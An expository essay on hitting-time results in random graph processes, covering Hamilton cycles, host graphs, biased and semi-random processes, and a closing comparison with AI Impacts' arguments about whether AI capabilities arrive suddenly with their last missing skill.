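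An ordinary Hamilton cycle needs two edges at every vertex, but half the vertices in this loose cycle need only one hyperedge. The local obstacle is therefore an isolated vertex. Jared León and Xizhi Liu prove in *Hitting time for loose Hamilton cycles in the random hypergraph process*, a preprint from October 2026, that with high probability a loose Hamilton cycle in groups of three appears when the last isolated vertex disappears. (Cycles with larger overlaps behave differently, as a later section explains.)

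Frieze and Xavier Pérez-Giménez had already found the sharp threshold in *The threshold for loose Hamilton cycles in random hypergraph* (2025), but noted that it was "not obvious" how to get a hitting-time theorem from their approach. The approach combines several perfect matchings, which requires every vertex to be in at least two hyperedges, but at the hitting time the vertex covered last is in only one.

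León and Liu solve this by reserving a place in the cycle for each low-degree vertex. For each such vertex v, they choose a hyperedge {v,a,b}, remove v, and require the cycle to pass directly from a to b. After finding a cycle through the remaining vertices, they replace each link ab with the hyperedge {v,a,b}. In the example, removing vertex 2 leaves a link between 1 and 3, and restoring it gives back {1,2,3}.

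To find the cycle, the proof adapts Kahn's deletion argument to count cycles instead of perfect matchings. Kahn's entropy inequality applies only to matchings, so the proof splits each vertex where two hyperedges meet into an incoming copy and an outgoing copy. The hyperedges then no longer overlap, and the cycle becomes a perfect matching of the new vertices. When comparing the shares of different hyperedges, the proof must also ensure that each rearrangement leaves a single cycle rather than several.

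León and Liu count a vertex as low-degree if its degree is at most (ln n)/100, which is below 1 until n exceeds 10^43. The proof is therefore about the limit of large n, but loose Hamilton cycles don't have the shortage that delays perfect matchings. With 1,000 vertices and about 2,300 hyperedges, the expected number of these cycles is about 10^110.

### The machine-assisted extension

León and Liu prove the theorem for groups of three in the main text of their preprint. They also state it for every larger fixed group size r, with n a multiple of r − 1, and describe a new proof for ordinary Hamilton cycles that doesn't use Pósa's rotations. They report that a large language model developed the hitting-time extension "semi-automatically" and then formalised it automatically in Lean 4, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

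They used GPT 6 Pro to discuss proof strategies, check and formalise the proofs, and improve the exposition. They also thank Wanfang Chen for using GPT to explore the extension to larger groups. The formalisation revealed gaps in that extension, which GPT then helped repair.

The Lean proof covers the hitting-time theorem for every fixed r ≥ 3, so it includes groups of three but not ordinary graphs. León and Liu give informal proofs for ordinary graphs and for larger groups in two unpolished drafts.

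The formal proof has an entry in Palomar, a registry of mathematics verified in Lean. According to *Palomar*, the post on the blog What's new that announced the registry, a reader has to check that Lean accepts the proof, that the proof adds no axioms of its own, and that the formal statement means the same as the informal one. The last check needs human judgement, because Lean can't verify that the definitions of the random process and of "with high probability" are the intended ones.

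The paper is still a preprint. If the formal statement correctly expresses the hitting-time theorem, the Lean proof supports the theorem independently of the written argument. The Lean proof doesn't cover the estimates of how many cycles exist for groups of four or more, which depend on the unpolished drafts.

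## On which underlying networks does the coincidence hold?

The ordinary random graph process can join any two vertices. A more general version starts with a fixed host graph, removes all its edges and adds them back one at a time in random order. The ordinary process is the case where the host is the complete graph. On any host, the graph cannot become connected until every vertex has at least one edge. On some hosts, though, it typically becomes connected much later than that.

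### Two cliques and a bridge

The simplest failure is an example from Gacitúa Fuentes and colleagues in which a single edge, the bridge, joins two large cliques. With 500 vertices in each clique, the host has 249,501 edges. On average, the last isolated vertex gets its first edge after about 3,740 edges have been added, but the graph stays disconnected until the bridge arrives. The bridge is equally likely to take any place in the order, so on average it arrives after about 125,000 edges. It arrives before the last isolated vertex disappears in only about 1.5% of runs. With a million vertices, this happens in about one run in 35,000.

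We can estimate how many bridges would repair this host. Suppose every vertex has d host edges, each present with probability p. The expected number of isolated vertices is n(1−p)^d, which falls to 1 when (1−p)^d = 1/n. At that density, a set of vertices with b host edges leading out of it has lost all of them with probability

(1−p)^b = n^(−b/d)

For the single bridge, b is 1 and d is 499, so the probability is 98.6%. With 72 edges between the cliques it would be about 37%, and with 333 edges about 1%. A few hundred of the 250,000 possible edges between the cliques are therefore enough.

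### The hypercube

The d-dimensional hypercube shows the coincidence despite having far fewer edges than the two-clique host. Its vertices are the strings of d zeros and ones, and an edge joins two strings that differ in exactly one position. For d = 10 it has 1,024 vertices and 5,120 edges, about 2% as many edges as the two-clique host.

The expected number of isolated vertices is (2(1−p))^d, which equals 1 at p = 1/2 for every d. About half the edges must therefore arrive before the last isolated vertex disappears. In *Evolution of the n-cube* (1979), Erdős and Spencer showed that the probability of connectedness tends to 0 for fixed p below 1/2, to 1/e at 1/2, and to 1 for fixed p above 1/2. Yu. D. Burtin had already proved the results for p below and above 1/2.

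The hypercube has no bottleneck like the bridge. Any s of its vertices have at least s(d − log₂ s) edges leading out. In the ten-dimensional cube, any half of the vertices have at least 512 such edges, and at p = 1/2 the probability that all edges in a given set of 512 are absent is about 10^(−154). After an isolated vertex, the most likely small component is an isolated edge, which has 18 host edges leading out. The expected number of isolated edges is d/2^d, or about 0.01.

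Larger sets were harder for Erdős and Spencer to rule out, because there are too many connected sets for a simple count to exclude them all. They showed that a set with unusually few edges leading out contains a much smaller subset whose neighbours make up at least a tenth of the set, which limits how many such sets there can be.

The step from a fixed density to the hitting time is easier in the cube than in the complete graph. The proof in Markbreit's notes finds a step at which every isolated vertex has all its cube neighbours in the largest component. No two isolated vertices are then neighbours in the cube, so no later edge can join them. In the complete graph such an edge is always possible, so the proof had to show that it was unlikely.

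Bollobás proved in 1990 that a perfect matching also appears at the same step. *Perfect Matching in Product Graphs and in their Random Subgraphs* extends both results to other high-dimensional products of small, connected, regular graphs, with one vertex left unmatched if the number of vertices is odd. Condon, Espuny Díaz, Girão, Kühn and Osthus proved that, for every fixed k, k Hamilton cycles with no edge in common appear on the hypercube when the minimum degree reaches 2k.

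### Expansion at two scales

Diskin and Geisler identify conditions on a host that are enough for connectedness, whatever else the host looks like. Every vertex has the same number d of edges, where d grows with n but stays below n^(1−a) for some fixed a > 0. They require two things:

1. Every set of up to n/2 vertices has at least c edges leading out per vertex, where c is a positive constant that can be small.
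2. Every set of up to Cd ln n vertices has at least (1−ε)d edges leading out per vertex, where C is a large constant and ε a small one. Nearly all edges at such a set therefore lead out of it.

For every fixed k, with high probability, the graph then becomes k-connected at the step when its minimum degree reaches k. The hypercube and a typical random graph in which every vertex has d edges meet both conditions.

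The proof for connectedness uses the second condition to exclude small components. Near the critical density, a component with between 2 and Cd ln n vertices would need almost d missing edges for each of its vertices, which is too unlikely. Every component is therefore either an isolated vertex or a large component with more than Cd ln n vertices. To merge the large components, Diskin and Geisler hold back a random batch that contains each host edge with probability 1/d. Suppose we divide the large components into two groups, and let A be the set of vertices in the smaller group. The first condition then gives on the order of c|A| host edges that could help connect the groups. The probability that the batch fails to connect them is exponentially small in |A|/d. Because there are few large components, the number of ways to choose the groups grows more slowly than this probability shrinks,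 provided C is large.

Their second theorem shows why a weak condition on large sets isn't enough by itself. They build a host graph from hubs, which form a good expander among themselves, and attach a cluster to each hub. Each cluster is almost a clique, but comparatively few edges join it to its hub.

For instance, a network could have a million vertices with 38 edges each, arranged as 25,000 hubs with a cluster of 39 vertices attached to each. A hub has 20 edges to other hubs and 18 to its own cluster. A vertex is isolated only if all 38 of its edges are missing, but a whole cluster is cut off if just the 18 edges to its hub are missing. When the expected number of isolated vertices has fallen to 1, about 36 clusters are still expected to have no edge to their hub. Isolated vertices disappear after about 30% of the edges have been added, but the clusters are not all attached until about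 43% have been.

In this host every set of up to half the vertices has a reasonable number of edges leading out, and very small sets expand almost perfectly. The bottlenecks are groups of intermediate size. Whether the coincidence holds for connectedness depends on how many edges leave a group compared with a single vertex, and on how many such groups there are. The coincidence requires a host in which cutting off any larger group is so much less likely than isolating a vertex that the number of groups cannot make up for the difference.

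### Hosts with more than n/2 edges at each vertex

For Hamilton cycles, a high minimum degree in the host also removes the bottlenecks. Johansson proved that if every vertex has at least (1/2+ε)n host edges, for a fixed ε > 0, then with high probability a Hamilton cycle appears as soon as the revealed graph has minimum degree 2. The two cliques fall just short of this minimum degree, since each of their vertices has about n/2 edges. If a host has 1,000 vertices, each with at least 510 edges, then however the vertices are split into two halves of 500, each vertex has at least 11 edges to the other half, so at least 5,500 edges join the halves.

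Without the margin ε, some of this still holds. By Dirac's theorem, n/2 edges at each vertex are enough for the host itself to have a Hamilton cycle, and Krivelevich, Lee and Sudakov proved that a random subgraph has one with high probability if p is at least a large enough multiple of (ln n)/n. But the exact coincidence can fail, as in an example by Johansson that Alon and Krivelevich report. The vertices are split into equal halves A and B, and the host contains every edge inside B and every edge between A and B, but none inside A.

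A Hamilton cycle in this host must alternate between the halves, because each vertex of A needs two edges to B and these n edges already make up the whole cycle. Every vertex of B therefore needs two edges to A. Edges inside B count toward its degree but cannot be part of the cycle. The minimum degree typically reaches 2 when the last vertex of A gets its second edge. By symmetry, there is then about an even chance that some vertex of B still has fewer than two edges to A. So in about half of all runs, the Hamilton cycle appears only after the minimum degree has reached 2, however large n is.

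This host has n²/4 edges between A and B, so its bottleneck is a shortage of vertices, not edges. The n/2 vertices of A have only n/2 neighbours in total, and the cycle must use all of them, alternating between A and B. Alon and Krivelevich leave open how far above n/2 the minimum degree must be.

They also show that the host's minimum degree can be lower if its edges are spread evenly enough. For positive constants α and β, it is enough that every vertex has more than (2α+β)n edges and that any two disjoint sets of at least αn vertices have at least a fraction β of all possible edges between them. With α = β = 0.1, for example, the host's minimum degree only has to exceed 0.3n. On these hosts and on Johansson's, k edge-disjoint Hamilton cycles appear when the random graph's minimum degree reaches 2k, for every fixed k.

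### Pseudorandom hosts

A pseudorandom graph is a fixed graph whose edges are spread about as evenly as those of a random one. The usual measure of evenness uses the eigenvalues of the matrix that records the graph's edges. An (n,d,λ)-graph has n vertices with d edges each, so its largest eigenvalue is d, and no other eigenvalue exceeds λ in absolute value. The number of edges between two disjoint sets of k and l vertices then differs from dkl/n, the number expected from an even spread, by at most λ√(kl). A smaller λ relative to d therefore guarantees a more even spread. In the two-clique host, λ is close to d, so the bound barely restricts the number of edges between the two cliques.

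Chen and colleagues proved in March 2026 that there is a constant C such that, if d/λ is at least C, a Hamilton cycle appears with high probability when the minimum degree reaches 2. The theorem has no other condition on d, but d must still be at least a large constant, because λ is at least of order √d unless the host is almost complete. Random regular graphs typically have λ of order √d, so they qualify once d is large enough.

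Earlier theorems required much denser host graphs. Frieze and Krivelevich's 2002 result applies only when d is at least of order (n ln n)^(3/4), an expression that is about 230,000 for a million vertices. Alon and Krivelevich allowed a larger λ but required d to be at least 10^8·n(ln ln n)/(ln n). Since d cannot exceed n, their theorem applies only when n has more than 900 million digits.

Chen and colleagues use the method outlined earlier for the complete graph. They replace each low-degree vertex with an artificial edge between two of its neighbours, then look for a Hamilton cycle through all the artificial edges. When d is at most 10 ln n, they count a vertex as low-degree if it has at most d/10^6 edges. With high probability, there are at most n^0.11 such vertices and every path between two of them has at least five edges, so the artificial edges are few and at least three steps apart.

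This is enough because Chen and colleagues prove that a strong expander has a Hamilton cycle through any set of at most n^0.12 prescribed edges that are at least three steps apart. They use Pósa's rotations. Each rotation drops an edge from the path, so the proof must ensure that the dropped edge is never a prescribed one.

The theorem also gives a sharp threshold for Hamilton cycles when d is at least of order ln n. The threshold is p = 1 − n^(−1/d), the density at which the expected number of isolated vertices falls to 1. For a million vertices, this is about 1.4% of the host's edges if d is 1,000 and 13% if d is 100. If d is much smaller than ln n, almost all of the host's edges must be added before a Hamilton cycle appears.

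The coincidence can hold without a large ratio d/λ. The hypercube's adjacency matrix has −d as an eigenvalue, so λ equals d and the theorem doesn't apply, but Condon and colleagues proved separately that the coincidence holds there.

### Networks with different kinds of vertices

In the regular hosts above, every vertex has the same number of possible edges. Gacitúa Fuentes and colleagues study hosts in which some kinds of vertex have far fewer than others. Each vertex gets a random type between 0 and 1, and the host contains an edge between vertices of types x and y with probability W(x,y), where the function W is a graphon. The host's edges then appear in random order.

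The theorem requires the graphon to be connected, which means that the types cannot be split into two groups, each with a positive share of all types, that have no edges between them. It also requires that few types have very low degree. If g(t) is the share of types whose vertices are joined, on average, to at most a fraction t of the other vertices, then g(t)/t must tend to 0 as t tends to 0. Under these conditions, with high probability, the graph becomes connected at the step when its last isolated vertex disappears.

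Without the first condition, the host would be disconnected, so the last isolated vertex could disappear but the graph would never become connected. Without the second, the host could have isolated vertices, in which case neither event would ever happen.

The graphon W(x,y) = xy fails the second condition, because g(t) = 2t for small t. Its hosts on 1,000 vertices have about 125,000 edges, but about 86% of these hosts contain an isolated vertex. The graphon W(x,y) = √(xy) meets both conditions. It also has types of arbitrarily low degree, but they are rarer, with g(t) = 2.25t² for small t, so the expected number of isolated vertices in the host is only about 4.5/n.

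A connected graphon rules out large bottlenecks in the limit. With high probability, every split of the host that leaves a fixed share of the vertices on each side has at least a fixed multiple of n² edges across it. In smaller networks, the coincidence may still fail. Suppose two equal groups have all possible edges inside them, and each edge between them is in the host with probability 0.001. With 200 vertices, there are about ten edges between the groups, and in more than half of runs the graph is still disconnected when the last isolated vertex disappears. With 1,000 vertices this happens in about 3% of runs, and with 10,000 it almost never happens.

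The least connected types of vertex determine the common hitting time, which is about r·(n/2) ln n edges if the average degree in the host is r times the lowest expected degree of any type. Suppose each vertex in one half of the host has an edge to any other vertex with probability 0.1, and the second half has all possible edges among its own vertices. Vertices then have edges to 32.5% of the others on average, and those in the first half have edges to 10%, so r is 3.25. The last isolated vertex disappears when vertices in the first half have about ln n revealed edges on average, and by then the average over all vertices is about 3.25 ln n.

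If some types have degrees arbitrarily close to zero, no multiple of n ln n edges is enough to connect the graph. For W(x,y) = √(xy), the number needed is of order n^(3/2). With 1,000 vertices, its 5th and 95th percentiles are about 8,600 and 66,000 edges. Their ratio stays close to eight however large n becomes, so there is no sharp threshold. The edge that removes the last isolated vertex still typically connects the graph. Other graphons with types of arbitrarily low degree do have a sharp threshold if those types are rare enough.

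Gacitúa Fuentes and colleagues conjecture that, for Hamilton cycles, the coincidence with minimum degree 2 holds under a third condition. If a group of types has no edges within it, the types it does have edges to must together be larger than the group. This excludes Johansson's example, in which the vertices of A have no edges to each other and all their neighbours lie in an equally large set B.

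## When does something other than the last local obstacle decide the moment?

The failures in the previous section came from weaknesses in the host graph. But even in the basic process, where any two vertices can be joined, the last local obstacle does not always decide when a property appears. Some properties depend on a constraint that cannot be detected by looking at any single vertex. And if a process favours low-degree vertices, the local obstacles can disappear before the graph has the global property.

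### One large component, many isolated vertices

The giant component forms when the average degree passes 1. In a graph on 1,000 vertices this takes about 500 edges, and about 370 vertices are still isolated at that point. At 693 edges the largest component typically contains half the vertices, and a quarter of the vertices are still isolated. The last isolated vertex typically gets its first edge only at about 3,450 edges.

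The average degree c determines when a giant component appears. There is no local obstacle to remove, because an isolated vertex cannot prevent a large component from forming elsewhere. Suppose we explore a component outward from one vertex, and each vertex we reach leads to c new ones on average. If c is below 1, the exploration soon ends. If c is above 1, it continues with a positive probability β, which solves β = 1 − exp(−cβ), and the giant component contains about a fraction β of the vertices.

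### Hamilton cycles with larger overlaps

In a random hypergraph, a loose Hamilton cycle appears when the last isolated vertex joins a hyperedge, but this changes when consecutive hyperedges overlap more. In a tight Hamilton cycle of triples, consecutive hyperedges share two vertices. For example, a tight Hamilton cycle on six vertices can consist of {1,2,3}, {2,3,4}, {3,4,5}, {4,5,6}, {5,6,1} and {6,1,2}. On n vertices, such a cycle has n hyperedges, and every vertex is in three of them.

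Narayanan and Schacht (2019), in *Sharp thresholds for nonlinear Hamiltonian cycles in hypergraphs*, proved that these cycles have a sharp threshold at p = e/n, where e is about 2.718. At that density, the average number of hyperedges at a vertex is

C(n−1,2) · e/n ≈ en/2

For n = 1,000 this average is about 1,355 edges per vertex, and typically every vertex has between 1,200 and 1,500. The cycle needs only three edges at each vertex, and the last isolated vertex disappeared when the average was about 7, so a shortage of edges at one vertex cannot explain the threshold.

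The number of possible cycles does explain it. Every cyclic order of the vertices gives a tight cycle, and reversing the order gives the same one, so there are (n−1)!/2 of them. Each is present with probability p^n, so the expected number is

(n−1)!/2 · p^n ≈ √(π/2n) · (np/e)^n

For n = 1,000, this is about 10^(−47) when p is 10% below e/n and about 10^40 when p is 10% above. We can see where the e comes from by building the cycle one vertex at a time. When k vertices are unused, about kp of them form a hyperedge with the last two vertices chosen. At the threshold, p = e/n, so there are about e ways to continue at the start, but fewer than one on average once fewer than n/e vertices remain. The geometric mean of kp over all steps is about np/e, which equals 1 at the threshold.

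If the expected number of cycles is small, there is probably no cycle, but a large expected number does not guarantee one. Narayanan and Schacht therefore compared the average of the squared number of cycles with the square of the average. If the ratio of the two tends to 1, the number of cycles is usually close to its average. For triples, the ratio stays bounded but does not tend to 1. By a formula in Chin's *Exact threshold and limiting distribution for non-linear Hamilton cycles* (2024), it is about 18 just above the threshold, so the comparison guarantees a cycle in only at least about one run in 18. By a theorem of Ehud Friedgut, a property without a sharp threshold must depend largely on some small, fixed structure. Narayanan and Schacht closed the gap by showing that the existence of a tight cycle does not depend on such a structure in this way.

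Chin traced the constant factor to random variation in the number of short segments from which a cycle could be built. After correcting for this variation, he proved that a cycle appears with high probability as soon as the expected number of cycles tends to infinity, however slowly. If consecutive hyperedges share at least three vertices, the number of cycles approximately follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is 1, there is no cycle in 37% of cases and exactly one in another 37%. The first cycles therefore appear one or a few at a time, whereas the first Hamilton cycle in a graph on 1,000 vertices typically appears together with more than 10^400 others.

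The transition is also much narrower than the one for connectedness. For hyperedges of four vertices that overlap in three, Chin's result implies that raising the probability of a cycle from 5% to 95% takes an increase in density of about 4.07/n, or 0.4% for n = 1,000. For connectedness, the width of the same 5% to 95% range was 56% of the midpoint.

### The square of a Hamilton cycle

Ordinary graphs have a similar example. The square of a Hamilton cycle consists of the cycle and all edges between vertices two steps apart on it. It has 2n edges, four at each vertex. Any three consecutive vertices form a triangle, so the square contains a triangle factor if n is a multiple of 3.

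The expected number of squares of Hamilton cycles is (n−1)!·p^(2n)/2, which passes 1 near p = √(e/n), or about 26,000 edges when n = 1,000. The expected number of vertices in no triangle falls to 1 much earlier, at about 14,250 edges. (The usual asymptotic formula gives only about 12,000, because it treats the triangles at a vertex as independent.) With a million vertices, the numbers are about 824 million edges for squares and 156 million for triangles. Daniela Kühn and Deryk Osthus also noted in *On Pósa's conjecture for random graphs* (2012) that triangle factors have a much lower threshold.

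In the square of a Hamilton cycle, the four neighbours of each vertex form a path, so every vertex of the graph needs four neighbours joined in this way. This stricter local condition does not seem to be the last obstacle, because at 26,000 edges on 1,000 vertices the average vertex already has about 520 such paths among its neighbours. In *The threshold for the square of a Hamilton cycle*, Kahn, Narayanan and Park (2020) see "no obvious analogue of isolated vertices" here. They proved that the threshold is of order n^(−1/2), removing the powers of ln n that remained in earlier bounds.

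Their proof adds the random edges in two batches, the first with a large constant times n^(3/2) edges. They take a possible square S, whether or not the graph contains it, and combine its edges with the first batch. For most choices of S, the combined graph contains a square that has all but at most 4√n of its 2n edges in the first batch. This gives a huge number of almost complete squares, and they show that the second batch is likely to complete at least one.

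Kahn and colleagues also conjectured that √(e/n) is the sharp threshold. Zhukovskii gives a proof in a 2025 preprint, *Sharp thresholds for spanning regular subgraphs*. The exact constant still calls for some caution, because *Sharp thresholds for higher powers of Hamilton cycles in random graphs* (2025) refers to a withdrawn draft by Zhukovskii with a result of this kind. The higher-powers paper proves the corresponding threshold, (e/n)^(1/k), when the added edges join all vertices up to k steps apart and k is at least 4.

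### Which constraint comes later?

Expected counts and local obstacles each set a minimum density for a structure to appear. For the structures considered here, the higher minimum determines when the structure appears, in the limit of many vertices. The table gives the average number of edges or triples at a vertex when each minimum is reached, for 1,000 vertices (999 for the perfect matching). It assumes a fixed number of edges, so some figures differ slightly from those for G(n,p) above.

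| Structure | Expected number of copies reaches 1 | Expected number of local obstacles falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton cycle in a graph | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| Perfect matching in triples | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| Square of a Hamilton cycle | 54 | 28.5 |
| Tight Hamilton cycle in triples | 1,360 | 11 |

In the first two rows, the figure for copies stays bounded as n grows, while the figure for local obstacles grows like ln n. Local obstacles therefore decide the moment once n is large enough, though 999 vertices is not yet enough for perfect matchings. For squares, the figure for copies grows like √n, faster than the figure for local obstacles, which grows like n^(1/3) up to a power of ln n. For tight cycles, the figure for copies grows like n and the figure for local obstacles like ln n. In both cases, the expected number of copies therefore decides the moment.

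Park and Huy Tuan Pham proved that expected counts give the threshold to within a logarithmic factor. As Zhukovskii explains, their theorem uses the expectation threshold, which is the highest density at which there is a list of graphs such that every graph with the desired property contains at least one of them, and the expected number of them in the random graph is at most 1/2. The list can consist of parts of the structure, so the bound also covers cases where a part has a small expected count even though the whole has a large one. The true threshold is at least the expectation threshold and at most a constant times the expectation threshold times the logarithm of the number of edges in the structure. Ordinary Hamilton cycles need that logarithm, but their squares do not. Akhmejanova and Kupavskii (2026) write in *Between the Semi-Random Process and G(n,p)* that many researchers expect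 a logarithmic factor exactly when there is a coupon-collecting obstacle.

### Favouring the weakest vertices

If isolated vertices delay connectedness, we could try giving them edges first. In *On two biased graph processes*, Amir and Lubetzky analyse a process that chooses each edge at random from the missing edges that touch an isolated vertex. Once no isolated vertex is left, it chooses from all missing edges.

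The last isolated vertex then disappears after about 3n/4 edges, with no factor of ln n. But Amir and Lubetzky's equations imply that about 15% of all vertices are still in isolated edges, which are pairs of vertices joined only to each other. A random edge touches a given isolated edge with probability about 4/n, twice the probability for an isolated vertex. Attaching all the isolated edges therefore takes about (n/4) ln n edges, instead of the (n/2) ln n that random edges would need to attach isolated vertices. For n = 1,000, the isolated vertices are gone by about 750 edges, and the graph becomes connected at roughly 1,800.

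With a milder preference for isolated vertices, the last piece to join the graph can be either an isolated vertex or a two-vertex component. *Connectivity thresholds for bounded size rules* (Einarsson, Lengler and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a rule that draws two random pairs of vertices in each round. The rule joins the first pair if at least one of its vertices is isolated, and otherwise joins the second. In the limit of large n, where n is the number of vertices, an isolated vertex joins last in 69% of runs and a two-vertex component in the other 31%. Near the end, both kinds of piece disappear at the same rate. Either pair can attach a given isolated vertex, with probability about 2/n each, whereas usually only the second pair can attach a given two-vertex component, with probability about 4/n. If the rule instead accepts the first pair only when both vertices are isolated, the graph becomes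 connected when the last isolated vertex joins, as usual.

The minimum-degree process, which Nicholas Wormald introduced, favours the weakest vertices throughout. As *On the pre- and post-positional semi-random graph processes* (2023) defines it, each step picks a random vertex of minimum degree and joins it to a random vertex that is not yet its neighbour. Let i(t) be the fraction of isolated vertices after tn edges. While isolated vertices remain, each edge starts at one, and its other end is also isolated with probability i. This gives

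i′ = −1 − i, so i(t) = 2e^(−t) − 1

which reaches 0 at t = ln 2. The minimum degree is therefore 1 after about 0.69n edges, and the same method gives 1.22n edges for minimum degree 2 and 1.73n for minimum degree 3.

Amir and Lubetzky report an earlier result that, in a version that allows repeated edges, the graph typically becomes connected when the minimum degree reaches 3. A rough count suggests why. If the average degree stays bounded, the expected number of components of a given shape with v vertices and e edges is of order n^(v−e).

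- At minimum degree 1, isolated edges have v − e = 1, so their number grows in proportion to n.
- At minimum degree 2, a separate triangle has v − e = 0, so the expected number of such triangles stays roughly constant however large n is.
- At minimum degree 3, the smallest possible component has four vertices and six edges, and its expected number is only of order 1/n².

In the uniform process, separate triangles are already extremely rare when the last isolated vertex disappears. In the minimum-degree process, the minimum degree reaches 2 so early that separate triangles are not yet extremely rare. Even so, this process needs only about 1,730 edges to connect 1,000 vertices, about half as many as the uniform process.

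### Capping the strongest vertices

Another way to favor low-degree vertices is to stop adding edges at high-degree ones. In the d-process, each new edge joins a random pair of non-adjacent vertices that both have fewer than d edges. With high probability, the process continues until every vertex has d edges, except one vertex with d − 1 if dn is odd.

Rucinski and Wormald (2002) proved in *Connectedness of graphs generated by a random d-process* that for every fixed d ≥ 3, the final graph is connected with high probability. For d = 1 it is a set of separate edges, and for d = 2 it typically consists of several separate cycles.

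The cap creates a failure that the uniform process does not have. If every vertex in a component has d edges, no later edge can join that component to the rest. Rucinski and Wormald call such a component dead. For d = 3, the smallest dead component has four vertices, all joined to each other. Such failures seem to be rare. In their simulations with 80 vertices, about one in 29,000 of the final graphs with three edges at every vertex was disconnected.

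*Behavior of the Minimum Degree Throughout the d-process* (2023) shows that the last isolated vertex disappears when on the order of (ln n)^(d−1) steps remain. For d = 3 and n = 1,000, the limiting formula gives an average of about 12 remaining steps out of 1,500. Rucinski and Wormald could not determine whether the graph becomes connected at the same step that the last isolated vertex disappears.

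### Choosing one end of each edge

In each round of the semi-random process, a player receives a random vertex and chooses which other vertex to join it to. Ben-Eliezer, Hefetz and colleagues introduced the process in *Semi-random graph process* (2018) and showed that the player can imitate the minimum-degree process by always choosing a vertex of lowest degree. This strategy removes the long wait for the last isolated vertices to gain an edge.

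Akhmejanova and Kupavskii's paper, a preprint from October 2026, measures how much choice this requires. In their version, the player must choose from s random candidates. With s = 1 there is no choice, so the edges are uniformly random, although they can repeat. With s = n − 1 the player can choose any other vertex. For every s between these extremes, the number of rounds needed is of order

n + n(ln n)/s

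for connectedness, any fixed minimum degree, a perfect matching and a Hamilton cycle.

The second term arises because a vertex stays isolated, whatever the player does, until it appears. Each round shows s + 1 vertices, the random one and its s candidates, so seeing every vertex takes about n(ln n)/(s+1) rounds. For a million vertices, that is about 6.9 million rounds with one candidate, 1.3 million with ten and 140,000 with 100. Connecting the graph takes at least 999,999 edges anyway, so the logarithmic delay becomes unimportant once s reaches about ln n, or 14 candidates here.

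This result gives only orders of magnitude, so it does not show whether two properties appear in the same round. When a player can choose freely, the fastest strategy removes all isolated vertices in about 0.693n rounds, but *A Fully Adaptive Strategy for Hamiltonian Cycles in the Semi-Random Graph Process* (2022) reports that no strategy can typically complete a perfect matching within 0.932n rounds. In the minimum-degree process, about 69% of vertices have exactly one edge when the last isolated vertex disappears. Many of these share their only neighbour with another vertex that has just one edge, which rules out a perfect matching. In the uniform process, such pairs typically disappear well before the last isolated vertex does.

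The known gap is smaller for Hamilton cycles. A player can reach minimum degree 2 in about 1.220n rounds. *Building Hamiltonian Cycles in the Semi-Random Graph Process* (2023) proves that a Hamilton cycle needs at least 1.265n rounds and gives a strategy that takes fewer than 2n. The lower bound comes from groups of edges that cannot all belong to one Hamilton cycle, even though every vertex has enough edges. Directing edges to the vertices with the fewest edges therefore eliminates low-degree vertices early, but the player still needs more rounds to get edges that together form a Hamilton cycle.

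## Who argues that an AI capability arrives with its last missing skill, and who disputes it?

The argument concerns composite capabilities, which are abilities of an AI system that need several component skills together. Driving a car, for example, requires steering, finding the way and noticing cyclists. The argument runs as follows:

1. A composite capability needs a minimum level of every component skill, and nothing else.
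2. AI systems develop these skills unevenly, so some are far above their minimum while others are still below it.
3. The capability is therefore absent until the weakest skill reaches its minimum, and present from then on.
4. By that time most of the other skills are well above what the capability needs, so the system starts out much better than adequate at them.

In the analogy with random graphs, a skill below its minimum corresponds to an isolated vertex, and the capability corresponds to connectedness. Without the words "and nothing else", the first premise would show only that the capability cannot appear before its last skill. The corresponding claim about connectedness is the easy half of the theorem. The rest of the proof rules out every other obstacle, but in the argument about AI this is assumed.

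An early version of the argument appears in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a 2018 analysis by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. AI Impacts considers about ten arguments that progress will jump near AGI and finds none of them convincing, though it calls the question open. Neither AI Impacts nor the later authors discussed below mention random graphs, so the comparison with hitting-time theorems is a reconstruction.

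### Self-driving cars and bicycles

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. On one ranking of chess programs, the best rating rose in 2007 by slightly more than five years' worth of progress. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare. AI Impacts had verified about five across all technologies and knew of several other likely cases.

This count leaves out quantities that start from zero. When a company makes its first scooter, the number of scooters of that brand goes from zero to one with no earlier progress. This happens with every new product and usually matters little. If we count a composite capability as absent until it is complete, it will always jump in this way. The more interesting question is whether anything people already measured and cared about jumps at the same time.

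Under the heading "uneven skills", AI Impacts says that a system needs some minimum ability in every respect to replace a person at a task. By the time it reaches that minimum, it is probably far better than a person in some respects. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for all circumstances, they might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common.

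AI Impacts replies that uneven skills cannot often produce large jumps, because the same effect should appear whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are common, but large jumps are rare.

It also disputes that a machine has to replace a person all at once. New technology can usually help people before it can do the whole job, so people can use its stronger skills long before its weakest one is adequate. Human drivers already navigate by computer, for example, so cars will not suddenly get better at navigating when the computer takes over the steering as well.

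But AI Impacts concedes an exception to this reply. Human drivers cannot use a computer's fast reactions while still steering themselves, so that advantage has to wait until the computer can drive safely. The exception is only partial, though, because automatic emergency braking already gives human drivers some of the benefit of those reactions.

How quickly people adopt the new technology matters too. Suppose self-driving cars hit cyclists a tenth as often as human drivers do. When self-driving cars account for 5% of all driving, the total number of these collisions falls by only 4.5%. Each car would be much safer from the first day, but a country's accident statistics would improve gradually.

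### If the last skill is so valuable, why is it still missing?

A second argument in AI Impacts' list, "payoff thresholds", does not depend on uneven skills. Even if a technology improves smoothly, its usefulness might jump. A boat that gets slightly better every year becomes much more valuable the year it can first reach the next island.

AI Impacts answers with a hypothetical about guns. Suppose guns can fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun that passed 500 would be a hundred times more useful. Manufacturers would be willing to develop the faster gun even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would not jump. The speed of the best gun may still jump, because so much effort went into raising it.

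For component skills, this means that developers who expect a large gain from the last missing skill will work on it first, so the weakest skill should improve faster than the others. Similarly, the graph processes that favour isolated vertices joined them to other vertices early, and other defects then determined when the whole graph became connected.

The reply assumes that developers can identify the missing skill and acquire it by spending money. AI Impacts itself calls the argument theoretical and does not know how well the evidence supports it. Its only supporting example is nuclear weapons, which brought a jump in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in destruction per dollar.

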